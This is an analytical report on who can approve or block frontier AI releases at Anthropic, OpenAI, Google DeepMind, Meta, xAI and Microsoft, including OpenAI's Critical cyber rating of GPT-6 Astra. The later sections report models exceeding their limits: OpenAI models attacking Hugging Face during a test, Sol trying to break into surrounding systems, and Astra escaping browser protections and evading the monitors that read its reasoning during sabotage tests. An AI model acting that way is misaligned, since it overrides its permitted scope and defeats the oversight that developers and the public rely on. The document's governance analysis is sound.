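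After the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. One reason is that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap, in *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and said it would remain true once the trust elected a majority of the board. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said she could see a similar crisis happening there. TheWrap added that directors would not easily forget who had nominated them, or why.

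The trustees' power to elect directors does not let them order a delay, so the trust is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch. If the trustees learned that a dangerous model would launch in ten days, they would have to persuade the existing directors to act, or find and install new ones and hope that they voted for a delay in time. Over several years, though, the power to choose directors could influence many launches, because executives would know that the trustees could change the board.

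Directors elected by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, judged that Anthropic had "kinda" kept its promise. After Jay Kreps, another director elected by the trust, left in May, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

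### The founders' share

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 created a second centre of power alongside the trust. Through a company called Founder LLC, Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Anthropic added this share after the first confidential version of the filing, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

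| Class of stock | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None in general | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

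Each founder still in the arrangement has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, so Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The share has no fixed expiry date, but it ceases to exist once enough founders have left.

The filing also changed how much control the trust's majority gives it. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust alone elects three directors, and stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on that committee. Stock exchange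 rules normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from this rule.

In a dispute with the founders, the trustees can therefore count on choosing three of the seven directors. For a majority, they also need the seventh director, whom the founders have a say in choosing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance. Zvi goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reading the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them.

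Anthropic argues that the founders' share protects its mission from market pressure. Outside shareholders who wanted faster launches could not elect directors to deliver them, and the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 either, and they still got what they wanted by other means. The share also does not protect the trust from the founders, whom the trust exists partly to check. They include the chief executive, the president and both people known to have served as responsible scaling officer. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each of them, so each would still have a large stake in the company's success after the gifts.

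### The trust and Risk Reports

Anthropic's safety framework gives the trust some direct powers. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and required their approval of the reviewers (Anthropic). It also formalised regular briefings for them. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows the review to be public or private and to cover all or part of a report.

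The trustees can also declare that Anthropic has removed so much from a public report that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. If they do, and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must commission a full outside review.

These powers partly make up for the lack of technical staff, because trustees who doubt the executives' account can ask independent experts to check it. Asking for a review does not stop a launch, since Anthropic doesn't promise to hold back a model during the 30 days reviewers have to comment. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have usually already signed the report under review.

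The trustees come closest to a veto when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. This happens when the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue because competitors' models would pose much the same danger even if it stopped. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If the comparison with competitors "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either could refuse.

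Extra scrutiny is sensible here. Almost any developer can point to a more careless one, and an executive under pressure will be tempted to use that as an excuse. Requiring two further bodies to accept the argument makes this harder.

But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. In practice, the two executives who approve the report probably make that judgment first. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, they need nobody else's approval, which gives them a reason to prefer that conclusion in a close case. Trustees who suspected this could ask for an outside review.

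The rule also applies only to Risk Reports, so it may not cover a launch that falls between two of them. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the directors could remove the trust's powers over its objection. To prevent this, the trustees would have to elect different directors, and they would need the seventh seat to be sure of winning a board vote.

### Doubts about the trust

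Some critics worry more about who the trustees are than about their powers. Paul Christiano, a researcher on controlling advanced AI, was an early member. When Kingston reviewed the trust in 2026, he counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. He thought they might understand foreign policy and economic disruption well, but saw less expertise in the danger of losing control of AI. The trust had five members again by the time of the share sale, but Zvi still described it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

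When the trust appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Shah had said that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed leaders who understood this (Anthropic). That understanding is relevant to part of the job, since trustees choose directors and advise on strategy. But to approve a Risk Report that rests on marginal risk, a trustee may have to judge whether a model might be hiding its abilities, which requires either technical knowledge or advisers who have it.

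Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, another critic, told the Associated Press that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, believes it will choose safety over money. But few of the investment managers who called him before the share sale asked about the governance structure, which may mean they don't expect it to cost them much.

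### No known refusal

Neither the SSC nor the trust is publicly known to have stopped a launch. The nearest case at OpenAI is GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the decision to the company and did not mention the committee. The SSC may have pressed for the delay or only heard about it.

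Few or no known interventions could mean that executives bring these bodies only models they expect to pass, in which case the bodies do influence management, but out of public view. It could also mean that the directors and trustees have approved whatever they saw. Yearly counts of the SSC's demands for further safeguards and the trust's requests for outside review would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

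## Who approves releases at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Anthropic both identify who approves a launch. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have also published safety frameworks, but most of them are less clear about who approves a launch. Meta gives two different answers, and xAI gives none. Microsoft also sells other companies' models through its cloud, so its reviewers can keep a model from Microsoft's customers even after the developer has released it.

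### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, requires staff to test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first outside release. Its thresholds are Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April, lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches either, staff add safeguards and assess the residual risk. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case. Google DeepMind then releases the model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

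As written, this rule is stronger than OpenAI's because the launch has to wait for approval. But it is binding only if the "governance function" is someone other than the executive who wants the launch.

Google DeepMind's framework covers governance in a single paragraph. The company mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but doesn't say who hears an escalated case or whether that person can overrule a refusal. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the section "thin". In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

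Google DeepMind is more precise about small trials. It may skip the capability tests for a low-risk release, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function has accepted the risk. Under a rule like this, Microsoft's Bing team would have needed approval for its test in India, however few users took part. The rule for updates is more open to dispute, because a new version needs a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. As in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, someone has to make that judgment, and Google DeepMind does not specify who.

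Google DeepMind's standard for approval includes marginal risk. If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count that in favour of its own release. Launches that depend heavily on this argument go to the same governance function as every other launch, whereas Anthropic sends them to its board and its trust.

### Meta

Meta published its current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published alongside it, describes the framework as significantly more rigorous than the first version. Under the framework, research and product teams review the assessment of residual risk, joined "as needed" by specialists from other departments. Then "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" can ask for more testing, demand better safeguards or approve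 the launch.

In a later section, Meta writes that deployment follows consultation with relevant teams and happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". This means the Chief AI Officer must always agree, which conflicts with the earlier passage, under which the director could approve a model alone.

Neither passage gives the director a veto. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and could approve a launch the director opposed. The teams that review the assessment can only advise. If the Chief AI Officer also runs Meta's model development, as the title suggests, the whole review is advisory.

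Meta does not name anyone who can overrule the Chief AI Officer on a launch. Its board of directors "provides oversight" of product and regulatory compliance, which is much weaker than a right to approve models. Meta also requires a risk review of new launches across the company to check beforehand that safeguards are in place. This could be a second release gate, but Meta does not specify who runs it or what happens if a product fails.

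Meta is developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the director and the Chief AI Officer. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had improperly approved a model would therefore be reporting it partly to that same officer.

Meta has the clearest rule on trials with a limited share of a product's users, like Microsoft's on Bing. If the new model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than the models in earlier trials or releases, Meta must make a preliminary assessment first. If the assessment reveals materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the trial begins. Meta also promises to describe in its public reports on new models the internal process that recommended each one for deployment. Those reports could show outsiders which of the two approval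 rules Meta follows in practice.

### xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, replaced its framework on 30 June 2026. Under the new version, xAI must complete safety evaluations before releasing a model publicly, and it promises to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable" (xAI, 2026).

xAI does not say who determines this. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but gives them no stated power over a launch. A one-paragraph section on governance refers to internal structures that meet legal requirements and to continuing compliance reviews. An outsider cannot learn from the framework who reviews a model, who decides, whether the reviewers can refuse or who could overrule them.

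The previous version, from December 2025, did not identify a decision-maker either, but it set two numerical conditions for deployment (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The second condition was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. xAI also said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks found with a particular benchmark.

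The June version has no numeric thresholds and no such exception for benefits. It sounds stricter because it bars xAI from releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable, but compliance is harder to check. Under the old rule, a researcher could have run MASK on a released Grok model and compared the result with xAI's limit. Now xAI can call almost any result acceptable without contradicting its framework.

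### Microsoft's own models

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which is separate from OpenAI's later policy of the same title, staff first look for early signs of dangerous capabilities, using general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment and a rating of low, medium, high or critical. If it is rated high or critical, staff must add safeguards until a new assessment rates it medium or low.

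Microsoft staff then send the results to senior executives with a recommendation to deploy. They must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will receive the model in a secure and trustworthy form. Microsoft writes that the "Executive Officers (or their delegates) will make the final decision", referring to the officers responsible for its AI governance program.

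Microsoft assigns the release decision most clearly of the four companies, giving it to executives whose job includes governance instead of to the head of a product team. However, like OpenAI, it sets no limits on who may be a delegate.

Microsoft's reviewers have no explicit right to block a release. They might be able to block one indirectly, because the officers approve or reject a recommendation to deploy, and staff who thought a model too dangerous could decline to write that recommendation. Microsoft has no procedure for that situation, and the officers could presumably ask somebody else to write it. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, but Microsoft does not mention any right for the directors to reverse a particular launch decision.

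Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It has not yet set risk levels for two of the five dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so staff worried about either one have no agreed threshold to cite.

### The joint board and other companies' models

Microsoft does not mention the DSB, its joint board with OpenAI, in the 2026 framework. The two companies may have dissolved the board, let it lapse, or continued it privately.

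Microsoft's framework covers the company's own frontier models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft has retrained it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It has no approval rule for a model that Microsoft only hosts on Azure, its cloud service.

According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its pre-deployment review in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. The following year's report describes "a central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since reorganised its internal standard around models, platform services and applications. It remains unclear who gives the final approval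 when Microsoft hosts another company's model.

### DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

Two decisions from 2025 show how differently Microsoft can treat models it hosts. In January the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1. The Verge's *Inside Microsoft's quick embrace of DeepSeek* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other senior leaders had pushed engineers to test R1 and get it onto Azure. The work took about ten days, which was unusually fast for Microsoft. The testers knew that the chief executive wanted the model online, though that doesn't necessarily mean their short review was careless.

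Microsoft moved much more slowly with Grok 4. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. The release had no system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, so customers had little safety evidence from xAI.

Microsoft had been preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry, its marketplace for AI models. In *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, Warren (2025) reported for The Verge on 7 August that Microsoft's red team had spent July attacking the model. One source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft decided on a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. The company would not comment on the record, so this account relies on unnamed sources, but test findings that Microsoft later published support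 it.

Microsoft lifted the restriction on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released the model, when it announced general access in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft said that it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month, put the model through safety tests and turned on its own content filters by default. Three other Grok models, including two "fast" versions of Grok 4, were already on sale in Azure AI Foundry.

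Grok 4 still lagged behind its competitors on safety. Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4*, warns customers that the company's evaluations found the model "less aligned than other models" that Microsoft had evaluated and sold in the same way. It was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft later offered another xAI model with much the same warning, describing it in *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* as "less safe than other models". If Microsoft has a minimum safety score for hosted models, a model can apparently meet it while doing worse than the rest of the range.

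The case for this approach is that Azure's customers are mostly businesses, which can read a warning and add their own checks, and that filters can catch some of what a poorly aligned model produces. But it means Microsoft's review of Grok 4 changed the date and conditions of the launch, not whether it happened.

A distributor is useful as a second gate because the developer does not control its reviewers. xAI could not dismiss or overrule Microsoft's reviewers, so for sales through Azure their refusal bound xAI more firmly than anything in xAI's own framework. xAI also wanted access to Microsoft's business customers, which gave it a reason to cooperate on safety.

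A distributor can only block a model on its own platform, though. People could use Grok 4 through xAI throughout the summer, and anyone could download R1 whatever Microsoft decided. Each refusal also works against Microsoft's aim of being the place where businesses go for AI models. Microsoft's reviewers could hold out against Musk, but it is much less clear that they could have refused Nadella, their own chief executive, who had personally pushed for both R1 and the earlier Grok 3.

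### Whether an outsider could spot an override

To recognise an override, an outsider has to know whose refusal counted. The four frameworks differ widely in how much they reveal.

| Company | Who decides | Who may overrule | What would break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Unclear; "escalation procedures" exist | A launch without that function's approval |
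| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or possibly the director | Nobody identified | A launch that neither had approved |
| xAI | Nobody identified | Nobody identified | A launch at "unacceptable" risk, as judged by xAI |
| Microsoft (own models) | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody identified | A launch without an officer's or delegate's approval |

xAI never gave anyone the right to refuse a launch, so if Musk went ahead over the objections of safety staff, nobody could show from the framework that he had overridden anyone. If Microsoft released a model after its officers had refused, a leaked email recording their refusal would be enough to show that they had been overridden. Microsoft established their right to refuse in one sentence that reveals no technical secrets, so confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving such a sentence out.

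The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". For governance and accountability, it gave Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. It did not grade Microsoft. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B, and OpenAI received a C.

These grades are only a rough guide to who can stop a launch. Three of the four indicators in that category concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. A company could raise its grade with a better whistleblowing policy without disclosing who approves its models. The index covers risk governance in a separate category, safety frameworks, in which Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Seven experts set their own weights within each category, and the published grades are averages.

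The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it graded xAI on the older framework. The Institute's reviewers complained that no procedure at xAI connected a missed threshold to a deployment decision. xAI has since made acceptable risk a condition of release, which answers part of that complaint, but it has also removed the thresholds.

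## Whether criteria fixed in advance hold under competition

xAI broke no rule when it removed its numerical limits in June 2026, because a developer that writes its own release criteria can also rewrite them. A developer gives up little when it adopts criteria in advance. The pressure to change them comes later, when a model has failed a test, the launch date is near and competitors are about to release their own models.

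### When breaking a rule pays

A company gains by breaking its own rule if

C > H + (p × F)

C is what the company loses by waiting. H is the harm the company itself expects to suffer if it launches, p is the chance that somebody catches it, and F is the penalty it would then pay.

The developer in the earlier invented case needed six weeks to repair its safeguards. Suppose each week of delay costs $50 million, so C is $300 million. The fine is $1 million, and the company thinks it has an even chance of being caught. Launching with weak safeguards carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. The company expects to pay only a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost business, so H is $100 million. The right-hand side comes to $100.5 million, so the company expects to gain almost $200 million by launching. Its calculation leaves out the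 other $900 million of expected harm, which people outside the company bear.

A fine of this size hardly matters, because even certain detection would add only half a million dollars to the right-hand side. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million before waiting would be cheaper.

Damage to a company's reputation is also a penalty, and for a well-known developer it may be much larger than any fine. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old promise to pause worked partly this way, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. But the public can punish only a breach it can recognise, so this penalty depends on how clearly the company wrote its rule.

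The answer also depends on who has the right to decide. A chief executive who answers to investors for growth bears most of C. A safety officer on a fixed salary loses almost nothing if the launch slips, so even a modest risk is enough reason to refuse. But if the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer may lose the job by refusing. An officer who owns 1% of the company also loses $3 million from the delay and bears $1 million of the expected harm, and so faces the same trade-off as the company on a smaller scale.

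The inequality leaves out conscience, and many people at these companies care about harm to others. But H depends on a guess about the chance of an accident. Someone who wants to launch can argue that the chance is 0.1% rather than 1%, which cuts H to $10 million, and colleagues would struggle to prove them wrong.

### How a criterion gives way

A company can usually get around a criterion without openly breaking it. It can interpret a vague threshold in its own favour, weigh the evidence as a whole, point to a more careless competitor, or amend the rule before launch. Each of these lowers a term on the right-hand side of the inequality, usually the chance that anyone can show a breach.

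OpenAI's threshold for a Critical model in cybersecurity is vaguely worded. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI does not specify how many systems are "many", or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

Better wording would solve only part of the problem, because the tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

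Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases. This cautious choice becomes more expensive as the required safeguards do. According to Williams and Freund's summary of Anthropic's own account, its old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

Holistic judgment also raises the question of who chooses the tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked whether the model had reached the Critical threshold in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two of its three tests for this threshold and added three new ones. OpenAI called the pass marks for the new tests preliminary and based them on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline.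 Astra missed all four marks. On predicting how mutations change a protein's function, for example, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60.

OpenAI published the new thresholds together with the scores, so outsiders have only its word that it didn't adjust them after seeing the scores, though there is no sign that it did. Astra also fell far short on both retired tests, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other. The change of tests therefore did not affect the result, though it could have in a closer case.

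Marginal-risk clauses allow a developer to take account of what competitors have done. Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
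- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful condition, because anyone can check whether OpenAI has met it. The duty to stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum standard for safeguards, but that minimum depends on the most careless competitor. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a poorly protected model is available, attackers can use it, so any single further model seems to add little risk. Several developers could each reason this way and together add a good deal.

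OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. It could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a competitor's model already poses the same danger. OpenAI could then argue that it had not lowered its requirements and so had nothing to acknowledge.

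Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it may loosen its safety restrictions in response to competitors. In 2023 it reserved the right to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. Version 2 of its policy allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case. Version 3.0 instead starts with looser requirements, and Anthropic adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

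Version 3.0 also has a clause that works in the other direction, committing Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top", but the cost limit weakens the clause because competition discourages expensive safeguards most.

### Anthropic's amendments

The safest way for a company to avoid a rule is to amend it before launch, because it then has not broken the rule. Anthropic has made two relevant changes, a small one close to a launch and a large one that it explained at length.

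Anthropic made a small change in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. The change narrowed a set of protections called ASL-3, which cover both misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that handle them. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.

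Without the amendment, Anthropic might have had to tighten its internal controls quickly, postpone Opus 4 or launch it in breach of its own policy. There are reasonable arguments for the change, since a company can hardly build models without trusting some of its engineers, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it. But Anthropic found the standard too demanding just when a launch depended on it, which gives more reason to suspect its motive than if it had made the same change a year earlier.

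Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further by ending Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The company also moved its most demanding security goal, protection against theft by foreign states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so government action was slow. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

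These reasons rest on a collective-action argument. The total risk depends on every frontier developer, so if Anthropic stops while others carry on, the world gets the same dangerous models from companies that may care less about safety. Anthropic would also lose its place at the frontier, and the company argues that it could then no longer do useful safety research. In terms of the inequality, C had become too large for one company to bear, and bearing it would not have improved safety much.

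The argument has some force, and Anthropic's history fits it. The company says that its policy compelled it to build better filters against weapons misuse, and that it could put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone at a reasonable cost. It kept the commitments it could manage and dropped those it expected to be ruinous. This is discouraging for anyone relying on such criteria, because a commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing would badly hurt the developer.

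The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whichever developer would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer can believe this about itself, and the most careful company left in the race would have the same reason to stay in.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to support it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause instead of pausing, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its models. They preferred the third option, and thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause in any case.

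They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong signal that could move governments to act, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies the launch anyway would not get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was firm when a footnote already made it conditional. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

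Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more while giving up little. It could have required board approval for every model above a certain capability level, for example, or guaranteed a minimum budget for its safety goals. Neither depends on what competitors do, so the collective-action argument is no reason to leave them out.

Version 3.0 removed a threshold that Anthropic's newest model was already close to crossing. Anthropic presented the new version as a change made before its models reached the higher levels, which would make it less suspicious than the change in May 2025, but this is not quite true of that threshold. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic had decided with some difficulty that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model could do so, Anthropic had to make a case that it had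 reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that duty along with the threshold, and kept only a much higher threshold, for a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a stronger promise than most. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

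In the summer of 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The pause covered some training of Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused the activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the others continue.

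OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause and said that many Astra workloads and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the new controls, and monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

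Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had imagined mostly in 2023.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating, and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Access went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

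| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards | Paused work that missed the new controls and continued the rest | Met only on a generous reading |
| Have adequate safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Met, in OpenAI's judgment |
| Have adequate safeguards before release | Leadership found the safeguards sufficient | Met, in OpenAI's judgment |
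| Expect to update the framework before any model is Critical | Announced a rewrite, then released Astra | Apparently not met |

OpenAI deserves credit for the rating because the evidence was mixed. Astra, working without human guidance, broke out of a browser's protections and took control of a well-defended operating system. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results as a reason to rate the model High. However, OpenAI had the safeguards ready by the time it made the rating official, so the rating no longer delayed anything. The warning of 7 August was a greater sacrifice for the company.

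Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly the promise is read. On a strict reading, development should have stopped completely until OpenAI had written down what a Critical standard required, and it did not stop. OpenAI could reply that in August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, that it specified new controls at once, and that it halted whatever did not meet them. The controls existed by the time of the formal rating. This interpretation is reasonable, but OpenAI chose it after the event, when a valuable model was at stake.

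The condition for release is harder to judge, because OpenAI described the safeguards it had built without first publishing a standard for them to meet. Astra did improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

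However, Astra was also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. OpenAI was relying on the same kind of monitoring to catch unauthorised actions after release. It considered the model's better behaviour more important, and that may be right. But if nobody has fixed a pass mark, different people can judge 91.5% a success or a failure. According to the system card, OpenAI's leadership made the final judgment after a recommendation from the SAG, so the people who stood to gain from the launch also decided whether the model was safe enough.

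OpenAI appears to have met its criterion as it chose to interpret it. It did not openly set the rule aside, and it does not seem to have amended it before launch, since the system card uses the 2025 definition of Critical word for word. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested in August that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency measures permanent. More than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI was still working on its new rules for training.

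The episode is still the best evidence that a threshold can slow a launch. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay on a flagship model, while its main competitor, Anthropic, did not pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause because its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that had led to OpenAI's. OpenAI has since held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

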